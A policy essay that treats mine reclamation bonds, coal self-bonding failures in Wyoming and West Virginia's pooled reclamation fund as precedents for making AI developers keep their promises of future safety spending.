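# Mine Reclamation Bonds and Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts as Precedents for Binding Future AI Safety Spending

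## Why promises to pay later fail, and the instruments that secure them

Mine reclamation bonds and nuclear decommissioning trusts are two kinds of financial assurance, which makes money available for an obligation if the company that owes it does not pay. Reclamation means restoring mined land and water to the condition the law requires. Decommissioning means taking a closed nuclear site out of service and removing enough radioactivity for its licence to end. Most of this work comes at the end of a project's life, when revenue has stopped, so many governments ask for the money, or a guarantee of it, while revenue is still coming in. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) lists landfills, oil tankers, offshore platforms and underground petrol tanks among the other American operations that must provide financial assurance.

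AI developers have similarly promised to devote a stated amount of computing power or research labour to safety at a later date, when their systems will be more dangerous. Whether the tools that bind mining companies could also bind AI developers depends on why companies fail to meet deferred obligations.

Much of the trouble comes from timing. Davis (2015) points out that a natural gas driller benefits at once, while the damage to others emerges slowly. By the time anyone understands that damage, the driller may no longer exist or may be unable to afford repairs. Both situations are common. Boyd put American business bankruptcies at about 60,000 a year around 2001, and he cites a federal study of 40 medium-sized landfill firms in which 37 had estimated assurance obligations larger than their net worth.

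A mining company that leaves its pit unfilled either cannot pay to fill it or does not want to. These two problems need different remedies, even though they have the same result.

### When the company cannot pay

Economists and lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm or obligation it is liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and will therefore treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

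In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. Society does best when the party minimises *x + p(x)L*, but a risk-neutral party with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. For example, a precaution that costs 2,000 dollars and cuts the chance of a 100,000-dollar accident from 5 to 1 per cent is worth taking, because it reduces expected harm by 4,000 dollars. A party with only 30,000 dollars skips it, because it reduces the party's own expected loss by only 1,200 dollars.

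Parties whose losses are capped in this way take too little care. They also engage in too much risky activity, because the same cap affects their decision to start. Shavell's example is an electric utility with 100 million dollars of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such parties also cannot be relied on to insure themselves. If the person with 30,000 dollars bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

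Shavell wrote about accidents, which may never happen. Reclamation is closer to certain, which makes the problem clearer. A mining company that expects to have 30 million dollars left when a 100-million-dollar clean-up falls due will count the clean-up as a 30-million-dollar cost. The company may then see a profit in a mine that would lose money if it had to pay for the whole clean-up, and so it opens the mine.

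Companies can also deliberately keep too few assets to meet their obligations. Boyd describes firms that retain little of their earnings, shelter assets overseas, or sell a business piece by piece and dissolve before the obligation comes due. He cites Ringleb and Wiggins, who compared the number of small companies in 1967 and 1980, before and after strict liability for harm became routine in American courts. They attributed a 20 per cent increase in small corporations to the wish to escape liability. Much else changed in the American economy over those years, so the figure is better evidence that this wish increased the number of small corporations than of how much it did so.

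One answer is to demand money or insurance before the activity starts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions about whether to take part and how much care to take, but also shut out some parties with few assets. His earlier paper illustrates the objection with a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of harm in a bad accident, but whose expected loss is only $100,000 because accidents are rare. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could comfortably pay that expected loss.

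That objection is much weaker for a mine. The cleanup bill is nearly certain, so the expected cost is about the same as the actual cost, and a company that could never cover it should not be mining. The objection still applies in part, because a company might be able to pay out of future sales without having the money today. Paying by instalments addresses that case but creates another problem.

### When the company could pay and no longer wants to

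Many solvent companies would also rather not spend money on a site that no longer earns any. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) described the general form of this problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A planner sincerely prefers a plan now but will prefer to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

Their subject was government policy. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they can foresee that once houses are standing, levees will become the best available policy. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. The same problem applies to patents. The promise of protection draws money into research, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it.

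In the mathematics behind the examples, a policy for the second period affects that period and, because people anticipate it, also affects what they do in the first. A planner who could commit at the outset would count both effects. Once the second period arrives, nothing can alter the earlier effect, so a planner who is free to choose the best action ignores it and departs from the plan. Kydland and Prescott argue against discretion but insist that policymakers are not "stupid or evil", and the planner in their model has fixed aims and makes no mistake about the facts.

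A reclamation promise fits the pattern fairly well. It helps a company get its permit, but twenty years later the ore is gone, and keeping the promise costs money and brings the company nothing in return. Kydland and Prescott note that the pattern appears for a dominant firm in a market as well as for a government. It fits an ordinary mining company less closely, because the company may never have meant to keep its promise, or may have a reputation to protect. An operator that wants another permit next year has a reason to finish the job that an operator closing its last mine lacks.

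Regulators face the flood-plain problem too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Its report *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) cites officials of the federal coal regulator, who explained that it can be hard to make a struggling operator add money to an inadequate bond because the demand might put the operator out of business. Regulators can easily threaten to insist on full security when coal prices are high, but by the time the threat matters, carrying it out may cause the default that the security was meant to guard against.

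Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate fiscal and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. Such measures help against a change of mind, but not when a company cannot pay. In that case, somebody must already have set money aside or agreed to pay in the company's place. If the company can pay, a court order or a big enough fine may be enough, since there are assets to seize.

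### The instruments

The eight arrangements below differ in where the money sits before anything goes wrong.

| Instrument | Who holds the money beforehand | Who pays after a default | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or other collateral | The regulator, or a bank account assigned to it | The regulator draws on the deposit | The use of the capital for as long as the deposit lasts |
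| Letter of credit | Nobody sets money aside, unless the bank asks for a deposit | The bank | An annual fee, a small fraction of the sum guaranteed |
| Surety bond | Nobody sets money aside, unless the surety asks for collateral | The surety company, in cash or by finishing the work | A fee, as a percentage of the sum guaranteed |
| Self-bond | The operator keeps it | The operator, if anything is left | Almost nothing |
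| Parent-company guarantee | The parent keeps it | The parent | Almost nothing |
| Pooled fund | A common fund that many operators pay into | The fund, up to its balance | Regular fees, often beside a smaller bond |
| Sinking fund | The operator or a trustee, depending on the terms | The fund, up to what it has accumulated | Regular payments until a set date |
| Segregated trust | An outside trustee | The trustee, from the trust's assets | The money paid in, plus the trustee's charges |

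Cash is the safest of these instruments for the public. Boyd calls it "particularly iron-clad", provided that the public authority is the sole beneficiary, an independent institution manages the account and nobody can alter the terms without the regulator's consent. The company gets back whatever remains after the work is done. But cash is expensive for the company. Suppose it earns 10 per cent on capital in its own business and 4 per cent on a deposit. Posting 100 million dollars in cash costs it 6 million a year in lost profit. If a surety charged 2 per cent, the company would pay 2 million a year and keep the 100 million invested in its business. A gap like this helps to explain why surety bonds made up 7.8 billion of the 10.2 billion dollars of coal-mine assurance that GAO counted in 2017.

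A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the government if stated conditions are met. It usually runs for a year and renews automatically while the operator's credit stays good. A well-drafted letter, Boyd explains, lets the regulator draw the money if the bank declines to renew and the operator has found no replacement.

A surety bond is a third company's guarantee, sold for a fee, that it will pay up to a fixed sum or finish the work if the operator defaults. Insurance companies sell these bonds, which resemble insurance except that the operator still ultimately owes the money. An insurer expects to pay claims for solvent clients as well as failed ones, whereas a surety pays only when the client does not, and can then pursue the client for repayment. The price of a bond therefore depends mainly on how likely the client is to go bankrupt. Boyd gives the example of a landfill, where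 bonds usually guarantee the capping and replanting that are certain to be needed, while insurance covers possible groundwater contamination.

The surety also has its own money at risk, so it has a reason to study the operator's books. The regulator then only has to check that the contract is valid and the surety is sound. The second check matters because sureties can fail. GAO's *Surface Mining*, which covers the American coal-bond market of the mid-1980s, reports that seven surety underwriters became insolvent from July 1985 onwards, affecting about 400 operators. It also found that some sureties wanted collateral worth as much as 100 per cent of the bond. At that level, the operator is posting cash and paying a fee on top.

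The Office of Surface Mining's *Reclamation Bonds* describes a self-bond as a legally binding corporate promise without separate surety or collateral, open only to companies that pass certain financial tests. GAO reviewed federal rules for coal and mineral mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that only surface coal mining allowed self-bonds. A court can enforce the promise against a company that has the money but has changed its mind, but if the company is bankrupt, the promise becomes another unpaid claim. The bond's value therefore depends on the regulator noticing the company's financial decline in time, and Boyd remarks that auditing corporate finances is not a traditional strength of environmental agencies.

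A parent-company guarantee makes the parent liable if its subsidiary doesn't pay. The parent must usually pass the financial test itself. The guarantee adds real security when a wealthy group has put a risky site into a subsidiary with few assets. It adds little when the parent depends on income from the same mines, because both companies would fail in the same slump.

A pooled fund spreads the cost of defaults across an industry. In the coal version that GAO describes, each operator posts a bond at a rate per acre, which may be less than the estimated cost of reclamation, and pays a fee on each ton mined. If an operator abandons a site, the pool covers the reclamation costs that exceed the bond. This works while defaults are few and scattered. Under a flat fee, however, a careful operator pays as much as a reckless one. Boyd makes the same criticism of tax-financed assurance funds, which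 give nobody a reason to reduce risk.

A sinking fund is built up through scheduled payments to reach a target sum by a set date. The money is often held in a segregated trust, where an outside trustee keeps it for one purpose, beyond the company's control and, if the trust is well drafted, beyond its creditors' reach. A company can also keep a sinking fund in its own accounts, where it may be tempted to borrow from it. Boyd prefers an independent trustee, with the regulator as sole beneficiary and responsible for checking that the payments arrive.

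### The arithmetic of a sinking fund

Let *C* be the future cost, *r* the yearly return after inflation and *n* the number of years. The company makes an equal payment at the end of each year. The last payment earns nothing, the one before it earns a year's return, and the first earns *n* − 1 years of returns. The payments and returns together add up to the payment times ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r. Setting that equal to *C* gives

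annual payment = C r / ((1 + r)^n − 1).

To fund a clean-up that will cost 500 million dollars in 40 years, at a real return of 2 per cent, a company must pay in about 8.3 million a year. Its payments total 331 million, and the returns supply the other 169 million. A single upfront deposit would have to be about 226 million, which few companies could afford before they had any sales.

The fund falls short if the site closes early. After 25 years it holds about 265 million, just over half of the 500 million the work costs. After 20 years, half the planned period, it holds only 40 per cent, because most of the returns come towards the end. Sites tend to close early for reasons that also hurt the owner, such as a fall in prices or a serious accident, so if the site closes in year 25, the missing 235 million falls due when the company is least able to pay it. Delaying the work until year 40 helps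 somewhat, because the 265 million grows to about 357 million without further payments, but this is still 143 million short. The fund also falls short if returns are lower than assumed. With the same payments and a return of 1 per cent, it reaches 405 million by year 40 instead of 500 million.

Boyd recommends shorter pay-in periods for this reason. Payments of 13.8 million a year over the first 20 years would reach the same target by year 40 without further payments, and the fund would hold about 371 million if the site closed in year 25. The other solution is to cover the part that the fund has not yet accumulated with a surety bond or letter of credit, which shrinks each year as the balance rises.

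### Paying for the work and punishing the default

Reclamation bonds and fines are easy to confuse because both take money from a company that has failed to do something, but they require different amounts. Under American coal law, the regulator estimates the cost of completing the approved reclamation plan and sets the bond at that amount. If the regulator seizes the bond, which is called forfeiture, the money pays for the reclamation work.

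A penalty has to be large enough to deter a company from walking away, which can take more than the cost of the work. If walking away saves 10 million dollars and the authorities catch and collect from half of those who do it, the fine must exceed 20 million before compliance is cheaper. Because the fine is meant to deter, its proceeds don't have to pay for anything in particular. But no fine, however large, deters a company that has no assets to lose. Boyd mentions a bankruptcy involving fines of hundreds of millions of dollars for breaches of petrol-station operating standards. Most of those fines received no priority among the debts.

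Bonds also deter operators somewhat from abandoning the work. An operator that has deposited its own cash loses the deposit if it walks away. It can often do the work for less than the regulator would pay because its machines are already on site, so if the bond is set at the regulator's cost, the operator is a little better off finishing. With a surety bond, the deterrent is the surety's claim against the operator for repayment, which weakens if the operator is bankrupt.

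Whether a bond covers the cost of reclamation depends on how well that cost was estimated. American regulators told GAO that more than 450 coal assurances were forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding pooled systems, the money covered the required reclamation in about 52 per cent of cases and fell short in 22 per cent; in the rest, the regulators did not yet know. Among cases with a known outcome, the money was enough in roughly 70 per cent. Officials blamed the shortfalls partly on operators who had departed from the mining plan and partly on water pollution missing from the estimates. Fines were a poor backstop, since the federal regulator could provide only about 2.8 million dollars in civil penalties from 2012 to 2017 for sites where the assurance was too small.

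### A promise of future safety effort

A safety-effort promise is an AI developer's promise to devote a stated amount or share of compute or research labour to safety at a later date. Compute is the computing capacity the developer uses to train, study and run its systems. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. A developer could run out of money before such a promise falls due, but more likely it will have the compute and want to use it for something else. The same chips could train the next model or serve paying customers, and those uses may be most profitable just when the systems have become capable enough for the promise to matter. A rival that promised nothing can put all its capacity into them. By the time the promise falls due, the developer has already gained any recruits, public trust or patience from legislators that making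 it would bring, and much of the benefit of keeping it would go to people outside the company. Even managers who were sincere when they made the promise may decide each quarter that the safety work can wait.

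## United States coal mines and self-bonding, 1977 to 2026

Before 1977, American coal companies left large areas of mined land with little or no reclamation. GAO reports that reclaiming those sites had cost about $3.9 billion by 2017, with at least $10.2 billion of work remaining. Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 partly to prevent this from happening again, and the Act required coal companies to post reclamation bonds.

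The 1977 law also let states make an exception for operators that looked financially strong and accept a self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt with about $2 billion of self-bonds outstanding.

A self-bond is the mining-law instrument closest to an AI developer's promise of safety effort, because only the company backs it. It is stronger than most such promises, though, because it is a signed contract for a fixed sum and a regulator has checked the company's finances.

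### No permit without a bond

A company applies for a permit and submits a reclamation plan. If the regulator approves the application, Section 509 of the Act, titled *Performance bonds* in the U.S. Code, requires the company to file a bond before it receives the permit. The bond is payable to the state or the federal government, and the company can forfeit it by failing to do what the Act and the permit require.

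The federal regulations in *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (eCFR, 2026) bar a company from disturbing any ground until the regulator has accepted the bond. Large mines open in stages, so a company may bond one block of land at a time, as long as it adds a bond before starting on the next.

The regulator sets the bond at the amount it would have to pay to complete the reclamation plan itself, with a minimum of $10,000 per permit. According to GAO, Kentucky's bonds did not always cover the work, partly because the state's estimates left out the cost of moving equipment to and from the site. In 2010, federal reviewers sampled permits in 23 states. In 10 of those states, they found at least one permit where they could not tell whether the bond was large enough.

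Reclamation costs change over the life of a mine, and the regulator must adjust the bond to match. In 2017 Wyoming reduced one mine's bond by almost $35 million because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour. In another case, an operator on Navajo land supplied an additional $5.7 million after the federal regulator allowed for inflation and found costs that the first estimate had missed.

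The company remains liable under the bond while it mines and for years afterwards. It must show that new vegetation has survived for five years in places with more than 26 inches of rain a year, and for ten years in drier places, such as Wyoming's main coalfield.

The regulator returns the bond in three phases. It can release 60 per cent once the company has refilled and regraded the land and controlled its drainage. It can release more once plants are established, as long as it keeps enough to pay someone else to replant. It releases the rest when the liability period has ended and the company has met every requirement. A company with a 100-million-dollar bond can therefore recover 60 million dollars before any plants are established.

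Most coal states run this system themselves, supervised by the Interior Department's Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE). In 2017, 23 of the 25 states with active coal mines did so, and each could decide whether to allow self-bonds.

### The self-bond test

Section 509 sets only a general standard for self-bonding. The applicant must show a history of solvency and continuous operation sufficient for it to insure itself. OSMRE had to translate this standard into numerical criteria, and it changed its position on them several times.

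OSMRE's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983) describes how the self-bonding rules changed. In 1978 the agency proposed to let a company self-bond for up to half of its net worth. The final rule of 1979 cut this to a sixth, in line with surety companies' practice. It also required a mortgage or other security worth at least as much as the bond, which removed most of the difference between a self-bond and a bond backed by collateral. Coal industry associations sued, and after a 1981 settlement OSMRE suspended most of the rule. The 1983 version set the limit at a quarter of net worth and did not restore the security requirement.

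Under the 1983 rule, a company needs five years of continuous operation and must pass one of three financial tests. OSMRE (1986) gives the ratios:

- a rating of A or higher on its most recent bonds;
- a tangible net worth of at least 10 million dollars, total liabilities no greater than 2.5 times its net worth, and current assets at least 1.2 times its current liabilities;
- fixed assets in the United States of at least 20 million dollars, with the same two ratios.

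A company's self-bonds may not total more than 25 per cent of its tangible net worth, which is its assets, excluding intangibles such as goodwill, minus its liabilities. To self-bond for 411 million dollars, a company would need a tangible net worth of about 1.64 billion dollars.

That margin is less comfortable than it seems, because much of a coal company's net worth can consist of mines and equipment whose value depends on the price of coal. Suppose a company with 2 billion dollars of tangible net worth has 500 million in self-bonds, the most allowed. If a slump in coal halves its net worth, the limit drops to 250 million, and the company must replace the other 250 million just when sureties and banks have become wary of the whole industry.

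Regulators also struggled to tell whether a company was within the limit. Operators' accounts describe their past finances, and a state may not know about self-bonds that the same operator has given to other states. If a company worth 2 billion dollars gave two states self-bonds of 400 million dollars each, each state would count only 20 per cent of the company's worth and think it was under the limit, when the total was 40 per cent.

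The largest gap concerned company groups. The financial tests apply to the company that applies for the self-bond or guarantees it, and a subsidiary that applies does not have to submit its parent's accounts. For example, a parent company might owe its lenders 6 billion dollars while its mining subsidiary has 3 billion dollars of tangible net worth and only 1 billion of debts. The subsidiary would pass easily and could self-bond for 750 million. But if 2 billion of its assets were loans to the parent, most of its net worth would be lost when the parent failed. Even without such loans, as GAO points out, the parent's obligations may draw on the subsidiary's assets. OSMRE officials said it would be hard to refuse a self-bond even if they knew the parent was in trouble, because eligibility depended on the applicant alone.

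The 1983 rule had let parent companies guarantee their subsidiaries' self-bonds, which makes sense when the parent is the stronger company. OSMRE's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations; Permanent Regulatory Program; Performance Bonds* (1988) extended this to third-party guarantors. By 2015, the stronger company could be the subsidiary, at least on paper. Squillace's *Reclamation Liability under the Surface Mining Control & Reclamation Act (SMCRA)*, a presentation at Columbia University, quotes an OSMRE fact sheet from February of that year. The agency accepted that Peabody Energy and Arch Coal might not meet the self-bonding requirements themselves, but defended their self-bonds because wholly owned subsidiaries that did meet the requirements had guaranteed them. It said that this practice complied fully with state and federal law. Arch and its subsidiary filed for bankruptcy less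 than a year later.

OSMRE wanted rules that a state could apply without hiring financial experts. In 1983 one commenter objected that a government accepting a self-bond acts as the public's surety and should require what a surety would. OSMRE agreed that regulators should consider an operator's compliance record but let them decide the details.

### Alpha, Arch and Peabody

Alpha Natural Resources was the first of the three to fail. In 2015 Wyoming found that Alpha had stopped meeting the self-bonding test, and ordered it to provide other security in place of a self-bond worth $411 million. Alpha had not done so when it filed for bankruptcy that August. Arch followed in January 2016 and Peabody in April. All three sought to reorganise their debts and keep operating rather than liquidate.

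Each made a deal with Wyoming. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Company | Bankruptcy filing | Reclamation liability in Wyoming | Promised to Wyoming | Share promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | August 2015 | 411 | 61 or 67 | 15 or 16 per cent |
| Arch | January 2016 | 486 | 75 | 15 per cent |
| Peabody | April 2016 | 790 | 127 | 16 per cent |

These sums come from Squillace, except the $61 million, which comes from GAO. GAO does not name the operator, but it appears to be Alpha, since the self-bond was the same size and the events match. GAO's lower figure is probably right, because GAO also gives the terms of the agreement.

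Wyoming received a superpriority claim, which would have put it ahead of other creditors for 61 million dollars if Alpha had gone into liquidation. In return, it promised not to enforce the self-bonding rules until Alpha had finished reorganising its debts. Squillace describes the deals as attempts to limit the companies' reclamation liability to a fraction of its cost. On GAO's account, however, the Alpha deal limited only what Wyoming could be fairly sure of collecting if the company collapsed, and Alpha would still have to secure the full 411 million if it survived.

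Squillace argues that such agreements were nevertheless illegal because the Act requires a bond that covers the full cost, so a mine still removing coal should have either posted one or closed. Several groups made the same complaint to OSMRE and the states. OSMRE sent several states a ten-day notice, a formal warning that gives a state ten days to correct an apparent violation or explain itself. Some states responded, mostly claiming that the bankruptcy proceedings had relieved them of any duty to enforce. By the time Squillace spoke, OSMRE had refused to pursue the matter further.

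The Interior Department also put pressure on coal companies by threatening to block transfers of federal coal leases to new owners, which require its approval. About 40 per cent of American coal came from federal land in 2016. Such a threat takes no cash out of a struggling company, but it can hold up a sale or restructuring that the company's creditors badly want. It also takes effect when new owners and lenders are putting money in, so someone can pay for a bond.

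Alpha's self-bond was replaced as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after Wyoming's order. By October 2017, all three companies had completed their reorganisation plans and had either replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, according to an Interior Department review cited by GAO.

### Why the demand for collateral came too late

An operator that stops qualifying for self-bonding must provide some other security or stop mining and reclaim the site. Either can put a company that is short of cash out of business. After looking at Alpha's accounts, a surety would probably have asked for collateral, perhaps for the whole sum. Alpha would then have needed up to $411 million in cash or in assets its lenders had not already claimed. If it had stopped mining instead, it would have lost the income it hoped would pay for reclamation.

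Wyoming judged that reclamation was more likely if the company kept mining, even without valid security. A simplified calculation shows why a regulator in that position tends to wait. Suppose a company allowed to keep mining has a 70 per cent chance of surviving and replacing a 400-million-dollar self-bond, and the state would recover 60 million dollars if it failed. Waiting is then worth 298 million dollars to the state on average, while closing the mine is worth only 60 million if it makes failure certain. Even if the chance of survival is only 10 per cent, waiting is worth 94 million.

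The calculation leaves out the land that the company disturbs while the regulator waits. If the company digs faster than it restores, its liability grows. Still, enforcement becomes attractive to the regulator only when the company is in very poor financial shape, and the company's managers and lenders can work this out too. If they expect the regulator to relent, they have little reason to buy expensive security early. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's example, people build on a flood plain because they expect the government to build levees.

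Small companies can also fail to provide more bond money when a state asks for it. In 2014 Utah recalculated the reclamation cost of a small mine and asked for $195,000 on top of the $445,000 it already held. The operator had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and it never paid the additional amount. In 2017 the state collected the original bond, which it had secured while the operator was still in business, and expected it to cover the work after all.

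The cost of treating long-term water pollution from coal mines almost always appears late. Regulators cannot approve a mine that they expect to cause such pollution, so the original bond includes no money for treatment. If the pollution appears anyway, regulators have to ask for the money near the end of the mine's life, when the operator may not have it.

As a middle course, Squillace suggests letting a mine that cannot afford a full bond continue only if it speeds up reclamation. This reduces the liability directly and uses workers and machines already on site. The company still has to pay for the work, but it can do so gradually. The Act also requires states to refuse new permits to anyone who owns or controls an operation that is violating it, and OSMRE keeps a database for tracing these connections. Refusing permits does not drain a company's cash either, but it has little effect on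 an owner who is leaving the industry.

### Did Wyoming's taxpayers lose anything?

Wyoming defends its decision by saying that the companies replaced their self-bonds and its taxpayers lost nothing. This seems correct about the self-bonds in these three bankruptcies. Self-bonding in the state also fell sharply. The three companies' liabilities in Wyoming had been almost 1.7 billion dollars, and in 2017 the state held 426 million dollars of self-bonds from all operators.

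But the state had taken a large risk to get there. Under the three deals, Wyoming was promised 263 million dollars, using the lower figure for Alpha, against liabilities of 1,687 million. That left about 1.4 billion without any special protection. If, for illustration, there was a one in ten chance that all three companies would be liquidated, the expected loss could have been as much as 140 million, though Wyoming might have recovered part of that by other means. Taxpayers bore this risk without being paid for it. A surety charging 2 per cent a year would have earned more than 11 million dollars for guaranteeing Alpha's 411 million over those 17 months, and would probably have charged a company in Alpha's condition much more.

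The result also depended on the mines still being worth owning. Wyoming produced about 376 million tons of coal in 2015, far more than any other state, and the companies' creditors had good reason to keep its mines open. If the companies had failed because nobody wanted the coal, there might have been no reorganised business to buy new bonds.

Waiting, rather than closing the mines, was probably Wyoming's best remaining option in 2015, given the self-bonds it held by then. Its earlier mistake was accepting so much unsecured liability from companies exposed to the same slump, and the good outcome in 2017 does not justify that decision. Wyoming's regulators seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since they later proposed stricter criteria for self-bonds.

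### The 2018 audit and what became of its recommendation

The bankruptcies led members of Congress to ask GAO for an audit of coal-mine financial assurance. In 2017 regulators held 10.2 billion dollars in assurance, including surety bonds, about 1.2 billion in self-bonds and roughly as much in collateral. The self-bonds were concentrated in eight states. Wyoming had the most, followed by Texas with 250 million dollars and North Dakota with 211 million, which was more than 60 per cent of North Dakota's total assurance.

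GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds for coal, partly because the risk had grown. OSMRE had justified self-bonding in 1983 by saying that some companies were so sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt, but three of the largest had now done so. GAO also cited a precedent from the Bureau of Land Management, which regulates the mining of metals such as gold and copper on federal land. The bureau had ended self-bonding for those mines in 2001, after similar bankruptcies. It argued that any operator sound enough to qualify for a self-bond should be able to get another kind of security without much difficulty.

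This is a strong argument, because a company that can buy a surety bond cheaply gains little from self-bonding, and if a surety wants a high price or full collateral, it has probably seen a risk that the state would otherwise carry for nothing. The industry responded by pointing to the burden on companies. Travis Deti of the Wyoming Mining Association told the Sheridan Press that his group was open to tighter rules, but that self-bonding gave companies crucial flexibility in meeting the federal bonding requirements. Fees on hundreds of millions of dollars of bonds are a real cost to companies, but they are roughly the cost of the guarantee that the public was providing for free.

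The Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. In August 2016 OSMRE had advised states to accept no new self-bonds until the coal market settled, which it did not expect before 2021, and the next month it had announced plans to revise its bonding rules. But after a change of administration, the department had already withdrawn the advice, and in October 2017 it had said it was reconsidering whether new rules were needed.

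Congress had not passed a law ending self-bonding either as of February 2026. GAO reports that a bill introduced in April 2024 would have done so but never left committee, and it could find no bill on the subject in the current session. Some states acted on their own. Virginia, for example, stopped accepting self-bonds. GAO's national total of 1.2 billion dollars dates from 2017 and may have changed a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to the amount outstanding today.

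### Delay as a way of not paying

A coal company can avoid paying for reclamation by putting the work off, without going bankrupt or breaking any promise outright. GAO's second coal audit, released in November 2026, suggests that this has become common.

Regulators had more than 5,000 coal permits on their books in spring 2025. GAO found that most had no associated coal production since 2000. Romero's *Coal mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages, watchdog says* puts the share at 56 per cent of 5,247 permits, or about 2,900. Hundreds of these idle sites remained unreclaimed. GAO also found that about 35 per cent of all permits were for sites being reclaimed.

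Some of the 2,900 permits without production may never have been for mines, because companies also need permits for facilities that produce no coal, such as loading and preparation plants. Many of the permits are also small. According to GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* (2026), the Appalachian region has 91 per cent of the permits but 40 per cent of the land. Permits there average about 210 acres, compared with about 7,000 acres in the western region. Since only 495 permits lie outside Appalachia, at least 2,400 of the permits without production must be inside it. The big western mines that caused the self-bonding crisis are a different problem, because most of their reclamation is still to come.

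Companies can save money by delaying reclamation. If a job costs 10 million dollars, a company that earns 6 per cent a year on its capital after inflation and waits 25 years needs to set aside only 2.3 million today. Keeping its bond in force for those years, at an annual fee of 2 per cent, adds about 2.6 million in today's money, so waiting halves the cost. A self-bond has almost no fee, so waiting saves more than three-quarters. The company may also go bankrupt before the 25 years are over, and then it might never pay. According to GAO, the longer land goes unreclaimed, the more likely the operator is to declare bankruptcy before finishing.

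The phased release of bonds does little to get mines to finish reclamation. Stacy Page, a former Wyoming mining regulator, said in The Sheridan Press article *Report shows slow rate of coal mine reclamation* that the last of the three steps is very expensive for most mines and that many have little motivation to take it. She belonged to the Powder River Basin Resource Council, which wanted self-bonding abolished. The council's report found that only about 2.4 per cent of the roughly 206 square miles occupied by 14 Wyoming mines had been recovered. That figure exaggerates the neglect, because some of the remaining land must have been in use or part-way through the ten-year wait for vegetation, but it does show that much work was still outstanding.

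To prevent delay, the law requires companies to reclaim land "as contemporaneously as practicable" with mining. The original federal rules defined this phrase precisely, limiting how much time could pass and how far mining could advance before reclamation. Reagan-era rules replaced those limits with the statute's wording alone. Squillace says the requirement has since proved impossible to enforce, especially at self-bonded mines. An inspector has little basis for citing a company when the deadline depends on what is practicable, and an idle company can always say that it may reopen the mine when prices recover.

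GAO found that none of OSMRE's four indicators of progress measures the time between a mine's last coal production and the end of its reclamation. OSMRE has not published its legally required annual report since 2020, and officials said they had other priorities. Ward (2026), in *Hundreds of mines stopped producing coal decades ago*, adds that federal and state regulators have neither forced the operators of these mines to act nor proposed any systematic remedy. GAO recommended that OSMRE start tracking how long companies take to finish reclamation, resume its annual reports and plan its future staffing.

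Staffing may be the hardest of these problems to fix. OSMRE's workforce fell 35 per cent, from 408 employees in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. Most of the loss came from deferred resignations, a government-wide hiring freeze and restructuring at the Interior Department. Officials told GAO that the department had done no strategic workforce planning beforehand and that the cuts had affected several parts of OSMRE's oversight.

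The agency meanwhile narrowed its own role in February 2026, when it completed a rule on how it handles suspected violations in states that run their own coal programmes. National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026) explains that the rule largely reverses one from 2024, which had let citizens report possible violations directly to OSMRE without first consulting the state. The 2024 rule had also let OSMRE send a ten-day notice about weaknesses in a state's whole programme, as well as problems at a single site. Complaints and notices then rose sharply, but according to OSMRE there was no clear sign that enforcement had improved. Under the new rule, which took effect on 23 March, the state must first receive notice of an alleged violation and a chance to correct it.

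States know their own mines better than a federal office does, and too many notices can waste inspectors' time. But a state that depends on coal for jobs and tax revenue has its own reasons to be patient with an operator, as Wyoming was in 2015. Outside groups challenged that patience in 2016 by complaining to OSMRE.

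## West Virginia's pooled reclamation fund and the coal sureties

Wyoming let its largest coal companies guarantee their own reclamation. West Virginia instead has a pooled fund, the Special Reclamation Fund, which is funded by a tax on every ton of coal. When an operator defaults, the fund pays the costs that the operator's bond does not cover. The 1977 Act permits such a system as long as the state has enough money to finish the work.

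In March 2020, a company with more than 100 mining permits ran out of cash. West Virginia told a court that taking over the company's mines could overwhelm the state's pooled reclamation fund and bankrupt the insurer that had guaranteed the mines' reclamation.

### Small bonds and a tax on coal

In 2001, the state legislature set bonds at between $1,000 and $5,000 an acre. They averaged $2,882, according to the West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021). The fund's actuary expected reclamation to cost $6,355 an acre at surface mines and $16,715 at underground ones. The average bond would therefore cover about 45 per cent of the cost at a surface mine and 17 per cent at an underground mine.

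Bonds had covered even less in the past. Reclaiming the sites that operators had forfeited by August 2019 cost $359 million. The bonds on those sites totaled $36 million, of which the state collected $27 million.

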